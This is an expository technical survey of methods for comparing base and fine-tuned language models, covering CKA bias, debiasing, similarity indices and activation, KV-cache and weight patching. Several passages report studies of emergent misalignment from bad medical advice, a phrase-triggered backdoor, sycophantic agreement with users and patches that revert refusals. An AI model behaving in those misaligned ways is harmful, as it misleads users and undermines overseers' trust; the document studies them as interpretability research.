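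### Too few inputs push CKA towards 1

With few inputs and many coordinates, CKA can exceed 0.9 for two tables of random numbers, even though it should be zero. If each state consists of p independent coordinates with variance 1, the inner product of a state with itself is about p, while the inner product of two different states is a random number of typical size √p. Both models' Gram matrices therefore have large positive numbers along the diagonal, and this shared pattern raises CKA.

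We can work out how large the effect is. If the two models are unrelated, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, and the numerator of CKA is about np². For each model, the squared entries of the Gram matrix add up to about np(p + n + 1). Dividing gives

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a more general approximation that reduces to this when both models have the same width. For 4,096 coordinates and the 290 inputs that Billa used, the approximation gives 0.93.

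Real hidden states are less affected because their variance is spread unevenly. If the components have variances λᵢ, the same calculation gives D/(D + n + 1), where D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ². D is the participation ratio, a standard estimate of how many dimensions the states effectively use. It equals p, the number of coordinates, when all components have the same variance, and 1 when a single component has all of it. Davari and colleagues note that it is usually far below p in trained networks.

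| Number of inputs | Expected CKA of unrelated states, D = 4,096 | Expected CKA of unrelated states, D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.005 |

So a low effective dimension reduces the bias from having few inputs, but a few directions then determine the score. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, D is 1.02, so CKA is nearly unbiased but still insensitive to the second component.

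A base model and its tuned version are related, so their true CKA is unlikely to be zero, but the bias still matters because it compresses CKA values into a narrow range. For states with p coordinates and equal variance in all directions, measured on n inputs, a true CKA of c appears as roughly (p + c(n + 1)) / (p + n + 1). With 4,096 coordinates and 290 inputs, a true value of 0.5 would appear as 0.97, so a dip of 0.03 could hide a large change. If the effective dimension is small, the same dip reflects a drop of about 0.03 in true CKA. A CKA curve is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the number of inputs and the effective dimension at each layer. The effective dimension can differ between layers, so the bias alone could bend the curve.

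### Correcting the bias

The debiased version of CKA removes the source of the problem by setting the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. Call the results K₀ and L₀. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of how drugs act on cells, writes out the corrected numerator:

h(K, L) = 1/(n(n − 3)) × [ tr(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 × 1ᵀK₀L₀1 / (n − 2) ].

Here 1 is a vector of ones, so 1ᵀK₀1 is the sum of all entries of K₀. The last two terms replace the centering step. Debiased CKA is h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L)). It can be slightly negative when two representations are unrelated.

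Murphy and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased CKA on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows, keeping one matrix at 1,024 columns and widening the other from 10 columns to 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose with the width, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared the layers of two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA was zero. With the recordings in the correct order, debiased CKA was slightly positive for fMRI scans but not for magnetic recordings, so the apparent match between the networks and the magnetic recordings came from the shape of the data matrices.

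Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use shuffling to correct any similarity index for chance. They shuffle one model's inputs many times, compute the index each time, and take a high percentile of the results as the new zero point. Scores below it count as zero, and scores above it are rescaled so that a perfect match still equals 1. If that percentile were 0.93, a measured CKA of 0.97 would become (0.97 − 0.93) / (1 − 0.93), or about 0.57.

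They used this correction to re-examine a popular claim that vision and language models develop increasingly similar representations as they grow. The correction largely removed the trend for CKA and related indices, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. Measures based on neighbours have a much lower chance level, which is k/(n − 1) for lists of k neighbours among n inputs and does not depend on the model's width.

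Gröger and colleagues also warn that the highest similarity found among many pairs of layers is partly due to luck, and more so in deeper models. Ciaperoni and colleagues made a similar selection when they picked the layer with the lowest CKA, but luck is an unlikely explanation because their CKA values were consistent across repeated runs.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that even debiased CKA can be far too low for perfectly aligned representations when researchers observe only a sample of both the inputs and the coordinates. The error grows with the dimension of the representation. This mainly affects brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the neurons. In a language model, researchers can record every coordinate, so they have little reason to sample them.

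### Do the indices track changes that matter?

Kornblith and colleagues validated CKA by training ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and checking how often each layer's most similar counterpart in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 to 15.1 percent for the CCA methods, though all the indices did reasonably well in transformers. This shows that CKA can match layers despite accidental differences between training runs. But comparing a base model with its tuned version requires an index that detects small differences between two models that are mostly the same.

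Ding and colleagues tested both abilities. They took a layer of BERT, whose states have 768 coordinates, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured how well a simple classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from what was left. They counted the deletion as detectable once it changed an index by more than the typical difference between two BERT models with different random starting weights. The results for the last layer were as follows.

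| Index | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point (80% at the start, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA reacts later than Procrustes distance because it squares each component's variance, which gives large components more weight. After a deletion, the CKA between the full and the reduced states is the square root of the share of summed squared variances that remains. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√s, where s is the share of ordinary variance that remains. If one component has variance 100 and 99 others each have variance 1, deleting the 99 small ones leaves CKA at 0.995 but raises the Procrustes distance to 0.76, more than half its maximum.

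PWCCA reacted earliest to the deletions but failed the other test. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a second model than from any other layer of the first model. CKA could tell layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance could do so only for layers four or five apart. In a larger benchmark, Ding and colleagues checked how well each index predicted differences in accuracy, and Procrustes distance performed consistently well. No index did better than chance on one set of models that differed in how well they handled unfamiliar data.

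The 97 percent figure probably makes CKA look less sensitive than it would be for base and tuned models. Ding and colleagues set the threshold by comparing models with different starting weights, and such models differ a great deal. A tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the natural comparison would be two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. These should be much more alike, so CKA could detect smaller changes. But it would still be least sensitive to changes in small components.

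Davari and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which CKA falls although little has changed. They proved that if one state of average length is moved far enough from the others, in any direction, CKA between the old and new states falls to about √D/(n − 1). With n = 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension D of 50, this is about 0.0007. They confirmed the effect in an image classifier, although they had to move the state a long way.

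Moving a whole group of states can change CKA over a much smaller distance. When Davari and colleagues shifted the states for all images of one class in a direction that kept the classes separate, CKA fell towards zero, even though the same linear classifier could sort both the old and the new states with over 90 percent accuracy. They also retrained a network to have chosen CKA values between its layers, producing one similarity map that looked like a carrot and another that looked like a goblin. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9 percent.

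We would expect alignment training to shift a group of states, even though nobody trains language models to have particular CKA values. If a model learns to mark harmful requests, as the four-block model did, the states for those requests move together and the rest stay where they are. Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general.

More recently, researchers have disagreed about how much the choice of index matters. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that loose and strict measures must agree under certain conditions. If two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no redundant parts, and their states in two adjacent layers match up to a linear transformation, then their individual coordinates must also match. They conclude that the choice of index makes little difference for hard tasks. This result is unlikely to help in comparing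 base and tuned models, because the two models perform different tasks and large language models seem to have many redundant parts. Training a random 1 percent of their weights, for example, can work as well as training them all.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, are more sceptical. They use stitching, which feeds the states of one network into the later layers of another through a small trained adapter and checks whether the combination still works. Earlier research had shown that image classifiers can pass this test even when they rely on different features of the image. So even a test based on behaviour can exaggerate similarity if the adapter is free to compensate for differences. They therefore train the adapter on artificial inputs that the first network cannot tell apart from real ones. If the second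 network does distinguish them, the combination performs worse. By this measure, networks trained to resist small malicious changes to images were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier studies had suggested.

### The same models can look alike or different depending on the inputs

The example of harmful requests shows how much the choice of inputs can matter to a similarity score. Suppose the base model's states vary equally in 50 directions, with variance 1 in each, so that a typical state has a length of about 7. The base model does not separate harmful from harmless requests. Post-training adds a fixed vector of length 7 to the state of every harmful request and changes nothing else. If a share q of the inputs is harmful, CKA between the two models is

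√50 / √(50 + 2s + s²), where s = 49q(1 − q).

| Share of harmful requests among the inputs | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Every row compares the same two models. Testing only harmful requests, which might seem natural in a study of refusals, would show no change, because the added vector is then a constant shift. General text with an occasional harmful request would show almost no change. A balanced mixture gives the lowest score, but that drop could still come entirely from a change in an earlier layer.

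In real models, too, similarity depends on the inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, and the same pair of models could score quite differently on different datasets. Scores varied most for pairs with intermediate average similarity and were stable for pairs with very high or very low averages. The study also found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately on a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million images. Studies of base and tuned language models often use only a few hundred or a thousand inputs.

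*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* provides the clearest example for language models, comparing Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The study compared nearest neighbours, though people sometimes cite such results as CKA values. For each text, it took each model's hidden state at the last token and found the 10 other texts with the most similar states by cosine. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. With the study's 2,048 web texts, chance agreement would be about 0.5 percent.

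The two versions diverged in the later layers on instructions from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The study shows the drop in agreement as heat maps without values, so its size is hard to judge. But a researcher who used only the web texts would have concluded that instruction tuning left Gemma's representations largely intact.

The choice of the last token may explain part of the contrast. A late hidden state at that position mainly serves to predict the next token. At the end of a news article, both models will probably continue the article. At the end of an instruction, the tuned model should begin an answer, while the base model may well continue the instruction, so their late states would have to differ. In that case, the drop in similarity shows that the models are about to write different things, which we already knew, but not where in the network the difference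 arose.

Neighbour lists can also depend on superficial features. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the study found that many neighbours of one web text ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. When the inputs were random strings of characters, the early and late layers grouped them by their last few characters. High agreement between a base and a tuned model could therefore mean only that both still group texts by their endings.

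The alternative is to average the states over all tokens. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) finds that states averaged over the tokens a model generates match a set of reference representations better than single-token states do, whether similarity is measured with debiased CKA or nearest neighbours. Averaging seems to remove what is specific to each token and keep what the whole text is about.

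Averaging over tokens helps when comparing content, but it can hide a change confined to a few positions, like the one in Laubrock's models. If post-training moves the state at one token by 7 and leaves the other 199 tokens of a prompt unchanged, the average moves by only 0.035. Computing CKA separately at each position avoids this, and it needs no extra runs of either model if both process the same prompt and answer.

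## What does exchanging activations between the two models test?

A similarity index can show that two models' hidden states differ, but not whether the difference affects behaviour. Cross-model activation patching tests this by copying activations from one model into the other. If the behaviour changes, the difference in those activations affects it, though training may have produced that difference by changing earlier parts of the model.

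### How a patch works

A patch from the tuned model into the base model has four steps:

1. Run the tuned model on an input and save the chosen activations, for example the output of one attention head at every token position.
2. Run the base model on the same input and overwrite its activations at that place with the saved ones.
3. Let the base model compute everything downstream with its own weights.
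4. Score the output and calculate how much of the difference between the two models the patch reproduces:

recovery = (patched score − base score) / (tuned score − base score)

If a refusal has a log-probability of −4 in the base model, −1 in the tuned model and −2 in the patched model, recovery is 2/3. Recovery can exceed 1 or fall below 0. It becomes unreliable when the two models score almost the same, because the denominator is then close to zero.

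Patching activations from the tuned model into the base model tests sufficiency, or whether they are enough to produce the behaviour there. Patching from the base model into the tuned one tests necessity, or whether the tuned model loses the behaviour without its own activations. Activations can pass one test and fail the other. If training makes two blocks each able to produce a refusal independently, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If training makes block 1 write a new mark and block 3 read it, the output of block 1 is necessary but not sufficient, because the base model's block 3 does not respond to the mark.

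### Why recovery is always high near the output

Researchers often replace the base model's whole hidden state after some block k with the tuned model's, at every token position. This gives the same result as running the tuned model's first k blocks followed by the base model's remaining ones.

When activations are patched in after the last block, only the final rescaling and the scoring step still come from the base model. Unless post-training changed those a lot, recovery there must be close to 100 percent, whatever the behaviour and wherever training changed the model. For example, if four blocks contribute equally to the effect, recovery after each is 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, but if the first block contributes all of it, recovery is 100 percent throughout. Both cases end at 100 percent, so a high value from a late patch, such as the one by Ciaperoni and colleagues, shows only that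 the effect has accumulated by then, not which blocks produced it.

The steps in the curve are more informative than its height. The rise from block k−1 to block k is the effect of replacing the base version of block k with the tuned one, when all earlier blocks are tuned and all later ones are base. But even a sharp step doesn't show which block produced the behaviour. The table shows three versions of the four-block model that learned to refuse, with whole hidden states exchanged in each direction.

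| What training changed | First block after which tuned states make the base model refuse | First block after which base states stop the tuned model refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 learned to write a mark that block 3 could already read | 1 | 1 |
| Block 1 learned to write the mark and block 3 learned to read it | 3 | 1 |
| Blocks 1 and 3 each learned to trigger refusal independently | 1 | 3 |

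In the second and third rows, a researcher who patched in only one direction would identify a single block, but which block would depend on the direction.

### Components, positions and scores

Overwriting only one component's output brings in less of the upstream change, but still some, as with block 3 in the original four-block model.

A patch can also be too narrow. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes four months after June, and accuracy rose from 36.3 percent to 72 or 73 percent, depending on the training method. Training visibly sharpened the circular patterns that represent the numbers in the hidden state at layer 18. But copying only the 14 dimensions containing the directly trained patterns into the base model raised its accuracy to just 37.3 percent. Copying the 16 directions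 in which the two models differed most recovered most of the gain. The first patch's failure is therefore weak evidence about the layer's role, since a slightly different patch worked.

The choice of token positions can reverse how a patch's effect changes across layers. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) replaced the hidden states of tuned models with those of the checkpoints they came from, either at every position or only in the prompt. One tuned model had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, which is known as emergent misalignment. Patching every position removed the misalignment at middle and late layers, while patching only the prompt removed it at middle layers but not late ones.

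Patching the prompt's activations after block k changes only what later blocks receive from the prompt, so patching after a later block changes less. The tuned model still computes every new token with all its own blocks. A researcher who patches only the prompt may therefore see the effect shrink as the patch moves towards the output, whereas patching all positions there would show the full effect.

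Even within one model, the depth at which the effect appears can depend on which behavior is scored. In a 14-billion-parameter model with the same kind of medical training, replacing the state after block 20 cut misaligned answers to general questions from 35.6 to 5.0 percent. The same replacement raised the quality of its medical advice only to 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the original model. Someone who measured only general misalignment would therefore place more of the effect at or before block 20 than someone who measured only medical advice.

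Scores based on fixed answer options can also overstate how much an intervention changes what a model writes. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, an exploratory forum post, added a direction taken from a bad-advice model to the activations of the original model. The original model's preference for safe options over unsafe ones fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, which is almost no preference. But 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 with a random direction of the same size.

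The same post reports that copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model into the bad-advice model raised the number of safe written answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, compared with 30 for the original model. How much training had changed a unit's weights was almost unrelated to how much patching that unit helped (rank correlation −0.17). However, the search tested only the 200 units with the largest weight changes, which would weaken any correlation, and the results come from a single run.

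### Entity tracking and the first cross-model patches

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find out why training on arithmetic improves an unrelated skill. They gave models a text that places seven objects in seven lettered boxes, then asked what one box contains. Llama-7B answered 66 percent of the questions correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82 percent.

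They first found a set of 72 attention heads that does this task in Llama-7B. When they fixed the outputs of all other heads at their average values, the 72 heads still reached 66 percent accuracy. The same heads reached 72 to 73 percent in the arithmetic models, while random sets of the same size scored close to zero. So the arithmetic models mostly rely on heads that already did this task before fine-tuning, though they need others to reach their full accuracy.

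The heads work in a chain. Some collect information about the queried box, others locate the right object in the text and pass on its position, and a final group, called the Value Fetchers, attends to that position and retrieves the object's name. Prakash and colleagues patched activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, one group of heads at a time. Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. Patching the heads that pass on the position also improved it substantially.

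Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one. The shared set of heads supports this, and so does Llama-7B's ability to use the other models' activations. But the patching result doesn't show that training improved the Value Fetchers themselves. They come last in the chain, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in the position information they receive. The result for the heads that pass on the position suggests that part of the gain arises in those heads or earlier. The study covers one task and three tuned models, one of which, a chat model, hardly improved on the task.

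### From one circuit to a search over all components

Asiaee uses the same kind of patch to search a whole model for the components that are responsible for the effect of fine-tuning. The search relies on the result that patching every component whose own computation changed reproduces the tuned model exactly.

The proof goes through the components in the order the model computes them. The patch gives each changed component its tuned output. An unchanged component computes the same function in both models, and its inputs already have their tuned values, so its output is also the tuned one. The next-token scores therefore match those of the tuned model.

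This holds only if the patch replaces each component's final output and everything outside the patched set is the same in both models, including the initial token embeddings and the scoring step. Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every component, so the guarantee covers only patches of nearly the whole model. Only experiments can show whether a small set is enough.

For a small set S, Asiaee approximates the effect of the patch with gradients, much as edge attribution patching does:

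patched score − base score ≈ Σ g_m · Δ_m, summed over the components m in S.

Here Δ_m is the tuned output of component m minus its base output, and g_m is the gradient of the score with respect to that output while the patch holds the other components in S fixed. The possible error grows with the square of the size of these changes and with the curvature of the score, which is how quickly its gradient changes.

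Holding the other components fixed prevents the double counting seen in the four-block model. Suppose component v copies component u, the score equals v, and tuning raises u by 1. Patching them separately gives each a gradient of 1, so their effects add up to 2. Patching them together fixes the value of v, so a change in u can no longer reach the score. The gradient for u is then 0, and the total effect is 1. Asiaee uses the separate effects only to rank components, then patches the highest-ranked ones together and measures the result.

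### Does patching find the right components?

To test the search against a known answer, Asiaee trained a small transformer with 16 attention heads, fine-tuned only three of them, and then used several methods to look for these planted heads. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between the three heads each method selected and the three planted ones, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A method that finds two of the three scores 0.5.

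| How the method chose three heads | Planted heads only | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in activation | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Greedy patching (repeatedly adding the head that helps most) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Random choice | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Choosing heads by the size of their activation change identified the planted heads perfectly in the simple case. Asiaee then turned three other heads into distractors by copying the planted heads into them and scaling the copies' outputs down to 5 percent. The distractors' activations changed as much as before, but these changes hardly affected the rest of the model. Choosing by size of change now failed about half the time.

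That method failed on the distractors partly because Asiaee measured the activations before the matrix that writes a head's result into the residual stream. Measuring what each head adds to the stream would probably have exposed the distractors. The averages also come from only five runs, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.16 for the patching and activation-change results with distractors. Greedy patching did well, but patching each head separately, which is the method Asiaee goes on to use in language models, was not clearly better than choosing by size of change.

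Where the patch was applied also limited recovery. Even patching the best three heads reproduced only 71 percent of the gain from fine-tuning, because training had also changed their output matrices, which act after the patch. In a simpler linear model that met the conditions of the proof, patching the planted components recovered 100 percent of the gain.

### Five components in Pythia

Asiaee next fine-tuned three copies of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, each on 1,024 examples from a different source. The sources were MMLU, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and PubMedQA, which contains biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. The candidate components were the model's 384 attention heads and 24 MLPs. The score was the average log-likelihood per token of the reference answer, including the end-of-sequence token that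 stops generation. The table shows how much of the gain in this score from fine-tuning the base model achieved when it received the tuned model's outputs for the highest-ranked components.

| Training data | Gain from fine-tuning (nats per token) | Top 3 components | Top 5 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.21 | 22% | 34% | 69% |
| MMLU | 3.82 | 74% | 93% | 98% |
| PubMedQA | 8.38 | 92% | 103% | 102% |

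Choosing components by how much their activations changed could do worse than choosing at random. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned on PubMedQA, the top five components by patching recovered 94 percent of the gain, and five random ones recovered 4 percent. The five with the largest activation changes recovered −71 percent, meaning that patching them made the reference answers less likely than in the unpatched base model.

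The high recovery on MMLU and PubMedQA is less impressive given what the models learned. The end-of-sequence token alone accounts for 89 percent of the gain on MMLU and about 62 percent on PubMedQA. MMLU accuracy rose from 22.7 to 23.9 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing. PubMedQA accuracy rose from 40.4 to 54.1 percent, but the tuned model answered "yes" to 99.7 percent of the questions, and always answering "yes" would have scored about the same.

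On MMLU, then, the five components mainly make the model stop after one letter. When Asiaee ranked components by their effect on MMLU accuracy instead, the new ranking was unrelated to the old one. On GSM8K, the end-of-sequence token accounted for only 6 percent of the gain, and the effect was spread over many more components. But the tuned model solved only 3.5 percent of the GSM8K problems, up from 2.0 percent.

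Learning when to stop is part of turning a base model into an assistant, so these results are relevant to post-training. They suggest that a simple change in format can pass through very few components, but they are poor evidence that changes in knowledge or judgement do too.

### Patching stored keys and values

In each attention layer, a token has a key, which helps determine how much attention later tokens pay to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Models store these vectors in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In a standard transformer, earlier positions influence later ones only through this cache.

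Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged the KV cache between three instruction-tuned models (the "base" models in this comparison) and versions they had fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 narrow tasks. Some tasks taught a convention, such as always answering in German. Others taught a disposition, such as endorsing a user's false claims, or a capability, such as converting Georgian spelling into pronunciation.

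Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the cache. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache, but 4.8 percent of its answers were misaligned when it used the tuned model's cache at all positions. Giving the tuned model the original model's cache removed most of the trained conventions and dispositions. Exchanging caches mostly didn't add capabilities to the original model or remove them from the tuned one.

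The original model often showed the new conventions when it received only the tuned model's cache for the prompt, so in those cases the tuned model's processing of the prompt was enough to produce the behaviour. Loos and Eberle also extended the patch one token at a time and found that its effect jumped at a few positions, mainly in the system prompt, at the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and at the last token of the prompt. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may be why they came to carry the behaviour.

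These experiments show which positions in the text a behaviour depends on, but not which layers, because the cache contains keys and values from every layer. They also show that a study could miss much of the effect if it patches only the positions where the answer forms.

Whether the tuned model needed its own cache depended heavily on how strongly it had been trained. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original model answered in German 78 to 97 percent of the time when given the tuned model's cache, across all LoRA learning rates in the main comparison. With the original model's cache, the tuned model stopped answering in German at the standard learning rate, but at 20 times that rate it still answered in German 86 percent of the time. Stronger training apparently added a second way to produce German, through the computation of the answer itself. Full fine-tuning had a similar effect to LoRA at about eight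 times the learning rate.

Narrow training may also make behaviour unusually easy to transfer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared each of 33 narrowly trained models with its original on random web text. The average difference between the two models' hidden states at the first five tokens often revealed the subject of the training, and adding that difference to the tuned model's activations produced text similar to the training data. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this signal. A signal present even on unrelated text should be easy to transfer by patching, so results from narrow fine-tunes may not hold for the broad post-training that produces an assistant.

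### Running tuned blocks on base states

Sharma and Trivedi tested a method they call activation stitching on 13 pairs of checkpoints. They replaced the whole hidden state after one block of a tuned model with the state of its earlier checkpoint, at every position and for every new token. The tuned models generally returned to the earlier checkpoint's behaviour, often with many tuned blocks still running after the patch. In a 28-block Qwen2.5-7B model trained on bad medical advice, patching after block 10 reduced misaligned answers from 35 percent to 4 percent.

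They warn that such a reversal does not show where the relevant change is. Training may have made it only in the blocks before the patch, or may also have changed later blocks that cannot produce the behaviour from the earlier checkpoint's states. To distinguish these cases, they also ran the tuned model's first blocks followed by the earlier checkpoint's remaining blocks.

For refusals, patching in the two directions gave similar depths in the three models tested. The depths differed for emergent misalignment and for a backdoor (a behaviour that a particular phrase triggers). Patching in states from the earlier checkpoint after blocks 10 to 17 removed these behaviours, but installing them in the earlier checkpoint required most of the tuned blocks. This resembles the second row of the table for the four-block model, where an early and a later block both had to change. A tendency to agree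 with the user never transferred completely in two of three models.

Sharma and Trivedi also checked whether simpler measures predict the depth at which a behaviour reverts. Across 29 combinations of models and behaviours, neither the distribution of weight change over the layers nor the size of the difference between hidden states predicted it reliably. The strongest correlation was 0.35, for the position of the largest weight change (p = 0.06). With so few cases, a moderate relation remains possible, but measuring weight change cannot replace exchanging activations.

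The training method mattered too. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same data, the patches that reverted its refusals were 10 to 19 layers later with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, and in some fully fine-tuned versions no patch reverted them. Like the results on caches, this suggests that stronger training makes a behaviour depend less on any one set of activations.

### Could the patch itself create or hide an effect?

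A patched model combines activations that would not normally occur together, so its behaviour may reflect the mismatch more than the effects of training. In Asiaee's results on GSM8K, patching all the attention heads recovered 74 percent of the gain, patching the heads and MLPs together recovered 100 percent, and patching only the MLPs gave −161 percent. The negative result is probably because the tuned MLPs' outputs are harmful when the heads around them still behave as in the base model, not because training made the MLPs worse at mathematics.

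Sharma and Trivedi tested whether any equally large disturbance would have the same effect as their patches. In Qwen2.5-7B, they added random noise as large as the difference between the two models' states, or rotated that difference in a random direction. Between 23 and 39 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 35 percent without a patch. Patching in states from unrelated text, or the average state, made the model's answers incoherent. The repair therefore required the earlier checkpoint's states for the same prompt.

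With a patch after block 14, a language model acting as judge rated 94 percent of the patched model's written answers closer to the earlier checkpoint's than to the other original model's in content, style and stance. This makes it less likely that the patch merely disrupted the misaligned behaviour. Fluency is weaker evidence, because a disturbed model can still write well. In the cache experiments, answers generally stayed coherent, except in a parsing task where up to 41 percent collapsed into repetition.

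A second objection is that patching along a single direction can accidentally activate a dormant pathway, a route that can affect the output but does not contribute to the difference between the two models. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, and later blocks read only the second. The tuned state differs from the base state by (2, 0), so the difference has no effect on behaviour. The projection of (2, 0) onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 is (1, 1), so patching only that component changes the second coordinate by 1, even though the two models agree on it. The output then changes, and the diagonal direction appears to carry the behaviour.

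Patching the whole hidden state exposes the error, because the second coordinate then stays the same and the patch has no effect. When patching one direction has an effect but patching the full state at the same place does not, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. Patching random directions of the same size is also useful but would not rule out a dormant pathway, since most random directions would also change the second coordinate.

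Backup components have the opposite effect and make important activations look unnecessary. In the third version of the four-block model, blocks 1 and 3 can each trigger refusal. Restoring the base output of either one alone changes nothing, so each has a necessity score of zero, even though restoring both stops every refusal. Patching components together as well as separately addresses this problem. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced up to four consecutive blocks of a chat model with base versions, the model kept refusing, but replacing some groups of eight blocks greatly reduced its refusals. In two other models, replacing even eight blocks did not greatly reduce refusals.

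A threshold effect can look much like a backup mechanism. When Sharma and Trivedi moved the hidden state gradually from the tuned model's value towards the base model's, refusals did not change until they had covered more than half the distance. Patches that each remove a small part of the difference could therefore all appear to have no effect. Gradient-based estimates at the tuned model's state would have the same problem.

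## Why does exchanging weights give a different answer from exchanging activations?

An activation copied from the tuned model contains the effects of everything that model computed before that point, whereas a copied weight contains only what training changed in that weight. In weight patching, researchers replace chosen weights of one model with the other model's and let the patched model recompute every activation. A weight copied into the base model therefore works on whatever input the base model supplies.

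### What each patch carries

Suppose a component multiplies its input x by a weight w. It outputs wx in the base model and w′x′ in the tuned one. Giving the base model the tuned activation changes the component's output by

w′x′ − wx = (w′ − w)x + w′(x′ − x).

Replacing a component's base weight w with the tuned weight w′ changes its output by (w′ − w)x, where x is its input in the base model. Patching in the tuned model's activation also adds w′(x′ − x), because tuning changed earlier parts of the model and so changed the component's input from x to x′.

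| What training changed | w | x | Tuned activation in base model | Tuned weight in base model | Base weight in tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input only | 2 → 2 | 1 → 3 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| The weight only | 2 → 5 | 1 → 1 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| Both, with no input in the base model | 2 → 5 | 0 → 1 | +5 | 0 | −3 |

A relay is a component whose input changed in tuning but whose weight did not. It still matters for the behaviour. Copying a relay's tuned weight into the base model has no effect, because the two weights are the same. Copying also has no effect for a component whose weight and input both changed, if that component receives no input in the base model. This test therefore can't distinguish the two. Copying the base weight into the tuned model can, because it weakens the output of the component whose weight changed and leaves the relay's output the same.

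Exchanging weights and exchanging activations give the same result when the exchange covers everything up to some depth, but different results when some of the upstream computation still comes from the other model.

### Heads that pass on a signal

The attention heads that Gupta and colleagues linked to following a user's hint seem to pass on a signal from elsewhere in the model, because restoring their query and output weights to the base model's values barely changed the Tulu SFT model's behaviour. It chose the hinted option on 81 to 82 percent of test prompts, compared with 80 percent before.

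Another of their experiments is better evidence that later layers did not have to learn much. They took the difference between the SFT and base models' activations at layer 12, at the position where the answer begins, and added it to the base model. The base model then chose the hinted option on 87 percent of 120 prompts, compared with 78 percent for the SFT model and 17 to 18 percent for the base model with a random direction added. The later layers still had their base weights, so they could already use the added direction to choose the hinted option. But the direction also did some damage, because without a hint the altered base model answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 79 percent for the SFT model.

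Laubrock found a similar difference between exchanging weights and exchanging states on a task about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Several base models judged these statements poorly, although a simple classifier could predict from their hidden states whether a statement was true, and post-training repaired the answers. Exchanging weights traced the repair to the middle layers. Exchanging states showed that, from mid-depth on, the repair's effect had reached the positions after the statement. At earlier depths, the states at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models. These findings are compatible because exchanging weights identifies the layers that produce the repair, while exchanging states identifies the positions that hold its result at a given depth.

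### Parameter grafting and block exchanges

Researchers exchanged weights to find learned skills before anyone called it weight patching. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, copied selected tuned weights into the pretrained model, which they called grafting:

grafted weights = base weights + γ ⊙ (tuned weights − base weights).

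Here γ is a mask with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave alone, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask initially selected the weights that had changed most, and gradient descent then adjusted it so that the grafted model did well on the task.

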